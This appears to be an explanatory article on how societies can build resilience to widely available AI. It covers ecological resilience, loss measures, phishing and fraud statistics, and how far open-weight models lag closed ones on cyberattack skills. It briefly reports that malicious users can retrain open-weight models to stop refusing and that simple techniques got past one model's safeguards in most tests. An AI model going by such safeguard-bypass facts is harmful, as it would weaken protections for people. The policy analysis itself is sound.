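# Societal resilience and adaptation to widely available advanced AI

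## What resilience and adaptation mean

New abilities in artificial intelligence tend to appear first in one or two laboratories, in models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. They spread as chips get cheaper, training methods improve and rival developers reproduce the result, until many people can use what one company used to control. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused. An AI system that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help an extortionist as well as the hospital's own technicians. As long as one company runs the only such system, it can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the ability is common, those controls cover only part of its use. Reducing harm from the rest requires changes to the things around the technology, such as the vulnerable software, the hospital's backups, the law, and the habits of people who open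 suspicious messages. Researchers and governments call this work societal resilience and adaptation.

### The basic terms

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many users. A blog essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explains why controls on models weaken as diffusion continues. Computing power costs less each year and developers need less of it to reach a given level of performance, so small firms and perhaps individuals could eventually train dangerous models, in more jurisdictions than any regulator could cover. Some developers also leave out safeguards, users find ways around them, and thieves could steal a model. The same capability often has both legitimate and harmful uses, so it is hard to remove the harmful ones without losing the others.

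Open-weight models speed up diffusion. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model because its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are public. The developer may still withhold the training code and data, so "open-weight" is more accurate than "open source" for most of these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, stresses that nobody can reverse a release. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on private machines. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. A malicious user can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. According to the report, the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

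Bengio and colleagues define resilience as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" the shocks and harms that reach them. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps an organisation resist cyberattacks. Dividing its network into sections, so that one infected part does not bring down the rest, helps it absorb an attack. It recovers by rebuilding its systems from backups that the attacker could not reach. Adaptation here means changing the system so that later shocks do less harm, for instance by requiring organisations to report incidents so that others can learn from them.

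The four-part definition is broader than the one in the same report's glossary, which leaves out "resist" and covers only absorbing, adapting and recovering. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a supplier can catch a dangerous sequence before making it, counts as resilience under the four-part definition but as ordinary prevention under the glossary's. The broader usage is now normal in writing on AI, where resilience covers more than the everyday sense of "bouncing back".

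Adaptation also has a wider meaning than the fourth function. It covers any change outside the AI system that reduces the harm from a capability, taking the capability's existence and spread as given. Better spam filters and compensation funds for fraud victims are both examples. The usual scheme sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In this sense, resilience is the capacity, and adaptation is one way a society uses it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which institutions assess a risk, work out a response, and put it in place at the scale the risk requires. A country that is good at assessing risks may still be poor at working out responses or putting them in place.

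The offense-defense balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. It shifts toward defenders when attacks become harder to carry out or do less damage. Wide availability of AI equips both sides, so whether it protects society or adds a burden that other measures must offset depends on this balance. Often nobody knows which side benefits more. Tools that help a company find vulnerabilities in its software also help attackers find them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that well-intentioned research on defense may advance attack.

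### The comparison with climate change

Much of this vocabulary is familiar from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means coping with the warming that happens anyway, for example by building flood defenses or planting different crops. In AI policy, safeguards on models and limits on access are the counterpart of mitigation. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that mitigation and adaptation can be pursued together, as hardly anyone thinks that building a sea wall is a reason not to cut emissions, or the reverse.

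The comparison with climate change fails in other respects. A criminal using an AI model can look for weak points in a defense, which a flood cannot do. Planners can project sea levels decades ahead, but AI capabilities have changed markedly within single years. Mitigation differs too, because each ton of carbon left in the ground reduces eventual warming, while restricting an AI capability may only delay its arrival. Others will reach the same level later at lower cost. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) discusses the argument that measures aimed only at models will lose effect as training gets cheaper and developers deploy powerful systems without safeguards. Unlike a warming climate, AI can also help people adapt to the hazards it creates, for example by repairing software and speeding up the search for vaccines.

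### Fast return and the capacity to persist

The idea that critical systems should be resilient came from ecology. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces the idea into infrastructure protection through *Brittle Power*, a book in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and acknowledged their debt to the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. Thorén (2021), in *Resilience*, calls the concept "famously messy" and thinks it has become messier over time. Much of the confusion arose because later users often dropped a distinction that Holling made at the start.

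Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. On a chart of predator numbers against prey numbers, each point is a possible state of the system, and the system's history is a path across the chart. Holling called the region where paths spiral back toward equilibrium a domain of attraction. Paths that start outside it lead away, perhaps to extinction. Stability describes how the system moves inside the region, while resilience depends on how large the region is and how much the forces holding the system there would have to change before the region could no longer hold it at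 all.

The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests, shows that an ecosystem can be resilient without being stable. Between outbreaks the budworm is very rare, because predators and parasites keep its numbers down. When a run of dry years coincides with stands of mature fir, it escapes their control, multiplies and destroys the fir over large areas, until it runs out of food and its population collapses. Spruce and birch, which the fir had been crowding out, then have room to grow, young fir grows back, and the cycle starts again. When Holling wrote, the forest had gone through six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is highly unstable, and Holling attributes its great resilience to that instability.

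His other case is a small crater lake in Italy. Its biological productivity stayed at the same low level for many centuries while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia nearby and slightly altered the flow of water. That much smaller change abruptly shifted the lake into a nutrient-rich state.

Holling (1996) later called both properties resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to a single steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can take before it shifts into another state with a different structure. Engineers concerned with the first try to build things that do not fail ("fail-safe"), while people concerned with the second look for designs that survive failure ("safe-fail").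 Pursuing engineering resilience can reduce ecological resilience. For example, wild herds on the grasslands of east and south Africa used to graze in intense bursts, which periodically favored deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses over more productive but more fragile ones. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. Output rose, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and a drought that the land would once have survived could then turn it into scrub more or less permanently.

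Holling also found a case where tight control succeeded. Birds and mammals hold their body temperature within a narrow band and have flourished, though they use roughly ten times as much metabolic energy as cold-blooded animals and have a smaller margin between life and death (about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with 40 for land animals without such regulation). Tight control can therefore last if somebody keeps up the effort it requires. Aiming for a payment system with no outages may be reasonable, provided its operators plan for that constant effort and do not treat a decade without trouble as evidence of a wide safety margin.

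Ecological resilience suits AI better than engineering resilience does, because it allows for change that does not reverse. The release of an open-weight model is a lasting change, like the Roman road, rather than a passing one, like a dry summer. The analogy is imperfect because attackers, unlike droughts, learn from failed attempts, and their tools improve in the meantime. Applying the concept to society also requires value judgments that ecology can leave aside. The budworm forest persists through the death of most of its mature fir, but a government could hardly call its health system resilient just because hospitals still existed after an epidemic. Somebody has to decide which relationships must persist and what losses are tolerable along the way.

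### Measuring the loss

Engineers needed a number, and the most influential one came from earthquake research. Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, proposed plotting the quality of a service over time, with 100% as normal. An earthquake pushes the line down, and repairs bring it back up. The loss is the area between the line and the 100% mark:

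L = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Here Q(t) is the quality of the service at time t, and the integral runs from the shock to full recovery. A smaller area means greater resilience. If recovery follows a straight line, the region is a triangle, and its area is half the depth of the fall multiplied by the time to recover.

A water utility that falls to 40% of normal service and recovers steadily over 10 days loses ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days of service. Another that falls only to 70% but takes 30 days to recover loses ½ × 30 × 30 = 450, a larger total loss despite the smaller initial drop. Bruneau's group named four properties that determine this loss: robustness (how little service drops), rapidity (how soon it recovers), and the redundancy and resourcefulness that help bring both about. Spare parts and trained repair crews can therefore be worth as much as stronger walls.

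The measure has gaps even for earthquakes. It counts a day with no water the same as two days at half supply, although a hospital that can get through two days at half supply may have to evacuate during a day with none. Drawing a separate curve for each service also misses how the services depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports were ready to operate again fairly soon, but flights stayed late because damaged roads and railways kept airport staff at home. Bengio and colleagues use this example to show how weakness in one system spreads to others.

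AI poses a harder problem for the formula, which assumes a single shock followed by a quiet period for repairs. Suppose instead that an attacker strikes both utilities every 20 days, with the same immediate damage each time, and that each utility repairs at its usual pace. The one that loses 60 points regains 6 a day and is back to normal ten days before the next strike. The one that loses 30 points regains only 1 a day. It is at 90% when the second strike comes and 80% when the third does, and the eighth strike, on day 140, takes it to zero. When attacks are easy to repeat, the speed of repair relative to the interval between attacks can matter more than the damage from any one attack. Better tools for the attacker would shorten the interval or increase the damage.

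The curve also requires a baseline, set at 100%, for the service to return to. Suppose a bank identifies callers by the sound of their voice, and convincing voice cloning becomes available to everyone. Restoring the old service would restore the vulnerability. If the bank never goes back, the area on the chart has no end point, and the calculated loss keeps growing even if the bank has moved to a better method. Analysts can set a new baseline, but the result then depends mostly on that choice, which is a judgment about what the service is for.

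### Anticipation and its limits

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, asked when a society should rely on resilience rather than anticipation, the attempt to foresee a harm and prevent it. In an article for the economics site Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky argue that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse, which is often impossible. Resilience requires less foresight and more of what they call generalizable resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communication and organizational capacity, which people can apply to problems nobody predicted.

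This argument depends heavily on the idea that wealth makes people safer. The two authors quote an estimate by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is even roughly right, precautions that slow growth lead to deaths that their supporters seldom count. By the same reasoning, tight restrictions on AI could hold back the tools and income that a resilient society would draw on.

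According to the publisher's description of *Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988), Wildavsky accepted trying to prevent some large harms but judged anticipation usually inferior. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described the exception. If a slight error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Trial and error is unsuitable for these dangers because people have to survive an error to learn from it. Most disagreement about AI resilience is about how many dangers belong in this class, and people who include an engineered pandemic may be content to deal with fraud by trial and error.

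Two features of AI complicate Wildavsky's reasoning. First, his typical hazards were industrial chemicals and new medicines, which do not learn, whereas attackers using AI can learn by trial and error. They can also use the general resources he trusted, above all knowledge and cheap communication. Second, developers test models before release, so a society may get some warning of a capability while few people have it. Such tests provide some of the knowledge he thought anticipation would usually lack, although they predict real-world harm poorly.

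The distinction between anticipation and resilience also differs from the one between restricting AI and adapting to it. A DNA supplier that screens its orders is anticipating a particular misuse, even though the screening takes place outside any AI model and works whoever has access to one. Wildavsky would have called much of what current writers call resilience anticipation, and it has the weakness he saw in anticipation, since the screening helps only if somebody has guessed the right threat.

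### Coping, adapting and transforming

Disaster researchers divide resilience into three capacities, which Gandhi and colleagues apply to AI. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond to, absorb and recover from a disruption. It includes emergency services, medicine stockpiles and teams that handle computer break-ins. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for and adjust to future challenges, for example by training more security specialists or requiring software makers to build security in from the start. Transformative capacity is the ability to change the system's basic structure so that society moves onto a better path. Vulnerability, by contrast, refers to the background conditions that make a society easier to hurt, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.

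These categories overlap. A weak health service, for example, is a vulnerability before an attack and a shortage of coping capacity during one. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and they also include transformative capacity in adaptive capacity. That is convenient for comparing countries by indicators, but it loses a distinction that may matter a great deal for AI. Replacing a telephone password with a stronger one is a much smaller change than redesigning how a whole country establishes who its citizens are.

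The categories can also conflict. Coping aims to preserve a system, while adaptation and transformation may require giving it up. Disaster researchers see this problem in towns that rebuild on the same flood plain, and with AI the same kind of harm can recur within weeks. A hospital that restores its old software from a clean backup has coped well, but it has also restored the flaw that let the attacker in. Replacing the software takes money, specialist staff and a few weeks of relative calm, and the emergency may have left the hospital with none of these.

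## Where society can intervene between an AI capability and its harm

A hospital that restores its old software from a clean backup after a cyberattack is responding late in a sequence of events. A developer built an AI system that could find a flaw in the software, that ability spread, a criminal used it, and the attack locked the hospital out of its records. Intervening at any earlier point would also have reduced the damage. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides such a sequence into five steps to help find measures that planners might otherwise overlook.

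### From development to impact

The chain from an AI capability to its harm consists of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Capability-modifying interventions target development and diffusion by changing what AI systems can do or who has them. Adaptation targets the later steps in three ways. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely even though the capability is available. Defense prevents harmful use from causing the initial harm or reduces that harm. Remedy limits the damage that follows. The table applies this scheme to spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their recipient) and election manipulation.

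| Step | Spear phishing | Election manipulation | Measures that act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes persuasive messages | A company trains a model that imitates voices | Capability-modifying: training the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the ability | Political operatives gain access to the ability | Capability-modifying: limits on access, protection of model weights |
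| Use | Criminals send the messages | Someone sends voters a fake recording | Avoidance: criminal penalties, identity checks on new accounts |
| Initial harm | An employee gives away a password | Voters believe the recording | Defense: spam filters, public warnings, records of where a file came from |
| Impact | Criminals empty the company's account | The result no longer reflects what voters want | Remedy: frozen transfers, compensation, a repeat of the vote |

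The line between defense and remedy depends on what counts as the initial harm. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, though it doesn't stop an employee from typing the password into a fake page. It is a remedy if the initial harm is the theft of the password, but a defense if the harm is the theft of money. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist than as a classification. For example, a bank that has thought only about filters may notice from the checklist that it has no plan for the hour after a theft.

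### How much each link is worth

A simple product makes the links comparable:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Avoidance mainly lowers the number of attempts, defense lowers the success rate, and remedy lowers the loss from each success. Suppose criminals send 10,000 phishing messages, 0.5% of them lead to a breach, and each breach costs $20,000. The 50 breaches cost $1 million in total. If AI lets the criminals send ten times as many messages of the same quality, the loss rises to $10 million. If avoidance, defense and remedy then each halve the factor they act on, 50,000 messages lead to 125 breaches at $10,000 each. The total loss is $1.25 million, which is still more than the original $1 million.

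Getting back to $1 million would require cutting each factor by about 54%, or one factor alone by 90%. If AI also made the messages twice as convincing, the equal cuts would have to reach 63%. Several moderate measures at different links can therefore have the same effect as one nearly perfect measure, but they have to keep improving as long as the attempts multiply.

UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system with about 23,000 employees, already receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at the gateway, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). Even with a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 potentially malicious messages could still get through.

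The product gives an average, which can mislead when a single success is enough, as when an intruder needs to fool only one employee to enter a hospital's network. If 1,000 employees each receive one message and each has a 0.5% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. Halving the individual success rate halves the expected number of victims, from 5 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one victim is still 92%. That reduction helps against thefts from many small accounts but does little to protect a network that one mistake can open. For such a network, additional money should probably go toward limiting what an intruder can reach.

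### Assessing, responding and measuring

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so institutions have to repeat the cycle of assessment, response and implementation. Evidence about a risk becomes available in stages: the computing power used in training, tests before release, data on how customers use the system, and incident reports. Institutions can compare possible responses by their cost, their effect on the risk and the burden they place on legitimate users. Measuring the results of the responses they implement then helps them make the next assessment.

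*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines resilience as the collective capacity to run this cycle. This definition is narrower than the capacity to resist, absorb, recover and adapt, because it leaves out how sturdy a society is at any given moment. Under it, a country with mediocre defenses that soon notices which ones are failing could be more resilient than a country with good defenses that nobody checks.

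People can easily neglect to measure whether a defense works when it seems obviously sensible, as with training employees to recognize phishing. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare providers run simulated phishing attacks every month, and selling these exercises is a multibillion-dollar industry.

### What phishing training achieves

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed a randomized trial of this training at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023, using ten different lures. Employees failed if they clicked the link. Those in the control group then saw an ordinary error page, while those in four other groups saw a training page. Each group's training page was either static text or an interactive exercise,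 and gave either general advice or advice about the specific email that had fooled the employee.

Failure rates in the training groups were on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%) in a statistical model that adjusted for the lure, the month and the employee's earlier failures. Training had a real effect, but the choice of lure mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a password reset, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. If clicks led to breaches at a constant rate, a 9.5% improvement would cut the $10 million loss in the example above to about $9 million.

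The employees had little chance to learn from the training. Only those who clicked saw it, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed just 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who left one unfinished. This may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish, although those who finished a static session had no such advantage. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference, as employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

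Other trials have had mixed results. The largest earlier one, as Ho and colleagues recount, followed 14,000 company employees for 15 months and found no benefit from training and some sign of harm. In a smaller follow-up, the same researchers found that trained employees did no better than those who had only received emails warning of the consequences of another failure. Most of the benefit may therefore come from an advance warning that reminds people the threat exists. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a more hopeful 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher, in which mindfulness training made people less likely to fall for a phishing message than either training in rules or no training. But they tested people only ten days later, and several studies of security courses have found that the gains disappear within one to five months.

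The San Diego trial covered a single healthcare employer and measured clicks rather than passwords given away. It did not examine whether training leads staff to report suspicious messages sooner, which could protect colleagues who have not opened them yet. Its lures came from a vendor's library of templates, so it cannot show how employees would fare against messages that AI had tailored to each of them. This limitation seems more likely to overstate the value of training than to understate it. Ho and colleagues suggest investing instead in technical measures, such as hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. These have usability problems, but they do not depend on staff noticing a strange address.

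### Fraud and the return of stolen money

British figures for 2025 allow a rough look at all three factors. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine financial institutions than the year before, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from the banking industry's trade body (UK Finance, 2026). In the same report, authorized push payment frauds, in which criminals trick people into making a transfer themselves, rose by only 7%, and losses from them by 19%. If both counts covered the same scams, the success rate would have fallen by about a third and the average loss per case would have risen by 11%. The counts do not cover the same scams, and BioCatch has a product to sell, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. The pattern would fit improving defenses against attackers who try more often and seek larger sums.

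It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, out of more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of every kind. The FBI believes many victims do not realize how far AI was involved, which would make $893 million an undercount. INTERPOL (2026) estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. That ratio does not show whether AI raised the number of attempts, their success rate or the amount taken in each. It may also partly reflect the gangs' skill, since the most capable ones may have adopted AI first.

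Remedies can recover a large share of the money if they start quickly. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Victims lost $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so the frozen funds equaled only about 4% of total losses. Another FBI program contacts people during cryptocurrency investment scams. It reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, and the bureau estimates that it saved them $226 million.

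Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund victims of authorized push payment fraud up to £85,000. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported in 2026 that no other country requires this. Banks returned £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of losses from this kind of fraud, according to UK Finance. Payment firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the PSR (2026), the payments regulator.

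A refund moves the loss from the victim to the bank, and the criminal keeps the money, so the total in the formula hardly changes. It still matters who bears the loss, because a sum that ruins a pensioner is a minor cost to a bank. The duty to pay also gives banks a reason to stop more transfers, so a remedy can strengthen defense. UK Finance argues that technology and telecommunications companies should share the cost, because 83% of cases begin on their services. Its members would gain from that, but liability does do the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the fraud most cheaply.

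### Fake recordings and elections

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Someone had used a voice-cloning tool, some listeners may have believed the message, and the result would have changed if enough of them had stayed home. Penalties for the caller intervene at the use stage of the chain. Labels on synthetic media and records of a file's origin intervene at the belief stage, but a label on a social media post doesn't help someone listening to a phone call.

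Remedy is the weakest form of intervention against AI manipulation of elections. Berlin repeated part of Germany's 2021 federal election in February 2024 because of administrative failures unrelated to AI. By then, the government it produced had served most of its term. A court that suspected AI manipulation would also need strong evidence that AI-generated fakes had affected the result, and evidence of what voters believed is much harder to collect than evidence of missing ballot papers.

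The formula does not fit elections well either, because the harm is not proportional to the number of people deceived. Misleading ten thousand voters might decide a close race but would not change the result of a landslide. Defenses can also do harm. Once the public knows that any recording might be fake, a politician caught on a genuine one can dismiss it as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. A warning campaign that made people doubt everything equally would reduce belief in fakes but still leave voters worse informed.

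### What the chain leaves out

The chain covers one method of attack at a time, but attackers can choose among several. Suppose the 10,000 messages in the earlier example were 5,000 emails and 5,000 texts, each type causing $500,000 of harm. A better filter halves the success rate of the emails, which would save $250,000 if the criminals changed nothing. If they instead switch half of their emails to texts, the harm from emails falls to $125,000 but the harm from texts rises to $750,000. The filter then saves only $125,000.

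Britain's fraud figures are consistent with criminals switching methods on a large scale. According to UK Finance, banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to take in 2025 through unauthorized fraud, where the account holder does not approve the payment. Losses from unauthorized fraud fell by 5%, or nearly £40 million, while losses from authorized push payments rose by some £90 million. UK Finance also reports that, among authorized push payments, losses to criminals posing as banks or the police fell by 12%, while losses to investment scams rose by 40%. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp increases in transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the refund rules cover. Annual totals cannot prove that the same gangs changed their methods, since new gangs may have arrived. But total losses rose by 4%, so judging the banks' defenses by unauthorized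 fraud alone would make 2025 look better than it was.

Multiplying the factors is also misleading when defenses fail together. If a filter and employees each catch 90% of malicious messages, 1% get through when their failures are unrelated, but 10% get through when the messages that beat the filter also fool employees. AI could push the figure toward 10%, because fluent, personal text lacks the clumsy wording that both filters and readers look for. Identity checks have the same weakness. BioCatch and the financial-crime software company Nasdaq Verafin, in their foreword to the UK Finance report, describe criminals using deepfakes to open accounts and feeding false selfies into identity checks. If a bank confirms its customers by photograph, video and voice, similar tools can defeat all three checks. Replacing one of them with a hardware key would probably add more protection than making all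 three stricter.

Some harms have no identifiable event. Public trust in recordings may decline over years, or institutions may gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until people cannot readily take them back. There are then no attempts to count and no obvious date on which to begin a remedy. Incident reports, on which the assessment step relies, would miss most of this harm. Even fraud victims, who know exactly how much they lost, often do not notice the part AI played. Repeated surveys could detect a fall in trust, but it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

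## How much time there is before a capability spreads

A bank that replaces voice identification with hardware keys has to choose a supplier, send a key to every customer and retrain its call centers. If criminals get convincing voice cloning before the bank finishes, the customers still waiting for a key are exposed. Adaptation therefore depends on how long a capability takes to become widely available after people learn that it is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer.

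### Two cost curves

The buffer exists because each new generation of the best models costs more to train, as developers use more chips, while the cost of matching an existing model's ability falls quickly. Toner estimates that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Policies can target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. A frontier policy covers whichever models are the most capable at the time, which few developers can afford to build. A fixed-capability policy covers models that reach a certain level, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, however cheap they become to build. Most fears about misuse concern fixed capabilities, because a model that can help attack the grid remains just as dangerous after a better model exists. Toner therefore thinks permanent restriction would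 fail to prevent misuse, though she favors short delays.

### What the buffer has to cover

The buffer is a difference between two dates:

B = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

Adaptation succeeds when the buffer, B, is longer than D, the time needed to put defenses in place. Suppose testers forecast in October that models will soon be able to break into hospital networks unaided. The first closed model that can do it appears in January, and an open-weight model follows in July. The buffer is nine months, including the six-month lag between the two models. If nobody recognizes the danger until March, the buffer is only four months, even though the lag is the same.

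Missing the deadline is usually a matter of degree. Suppose the hospitals need 12 months to protect themselves, and a steady number finish each month. With a nine-month buffer, a quarter are still unprotected when the capability spreads, and the last one finishes three months later. With a four-month buffer, two-thirds are unprotected, and the last one finishes eight months later. If D is the number of months needed and B is the buffer, hospitals are exposed for an average of (D − B)² / 2D months, which is about 0.4 months in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Losing five months of buffer therefore multiplies the exposure by about seven. Even the smaller exposure may be too much if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

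One way to lengthen the buffer is to forecast earlier, for instance through uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. But early forecasts are less certain, and a hospital board may not spend money on a danger that testers say models are only close to posing, so an earlier forecast helps only if it persuades people to act.

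The second way is to delay wide release, by keeping a new model private or offering it only to selected users. But a developer can delay only its own models. If five companies can build a capability and four hold it back for a year, the buffer still ends when the fifth publishes its weights.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers can measure one part of the buffer fairly well, which is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, it used these scores to measure how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, took about 14 months to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was for a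 time level with the best closed model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. An earlier estimate was three months, but the increase is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the earlier estimate's uncertainty range included four months and the two methods differ.

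A lag measured in days also keeps growing until a better open-weight model is released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The 64-day figure matters more for adaptation than the 93-day one because the capability spread on November 4. But 64 days is the lag only for Kimi's highest score. If Kimi was also the first open-weight model to match some lower scores, closed models had reached those earlier, so the lag for them was longer.

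Counting those lower levels separately gives longer gaps. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each one to when an open-weight model did. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot download. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI also gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too short. Technical faults may explain some of the difference, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, where a poor setup can lower the scores.

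The choice of benchmarks matters over longer periods too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says it is a mistake to compare all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. When the best closed models score near the maximum on an old test, an open-weight model can catch up in score without catching up in ability. A real attack on an unfamiliar network probably resembles a private test more than a public one, which would favor the longer estimates. But this inference rests on tests of general ability, and the lag in one dangerous skill can be quite different.

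### The lag in cyberattack skills

Researchers have measured hacking more than any other dangerous skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

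AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders, so they are better for comparing models than for judging what a model could do to a well-run company.

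In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag, using a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The six to seven months are counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was already out in August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it. Counted from its release, the lag was probably closer to five months, well within the British range.

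In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the time before similar models appeared to look for flaws in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report, reported that similarly capable models had arrived. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

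Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones. Epoch AI's scores only partly support Anthropic's account, since they put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. The buffer had ended by September if the capability that matters is building a working exploit unaided, but some of it was left if the standard is doing so as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone setting a fixed-capability target has to choose the level in advance, or people will argue over whether the deadline has passed.

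In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had already caught up with the strongest closed models, and that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed they could keep these abilities from malicious users. Tests do not support the claim that open-weight models had caught up by then. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Uren's conclusion is still good advice for organizations, because a hospital that needs a year to replace its software should start at once whether the remaining gap is zero or five months.

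### Models that nobody outside has seen

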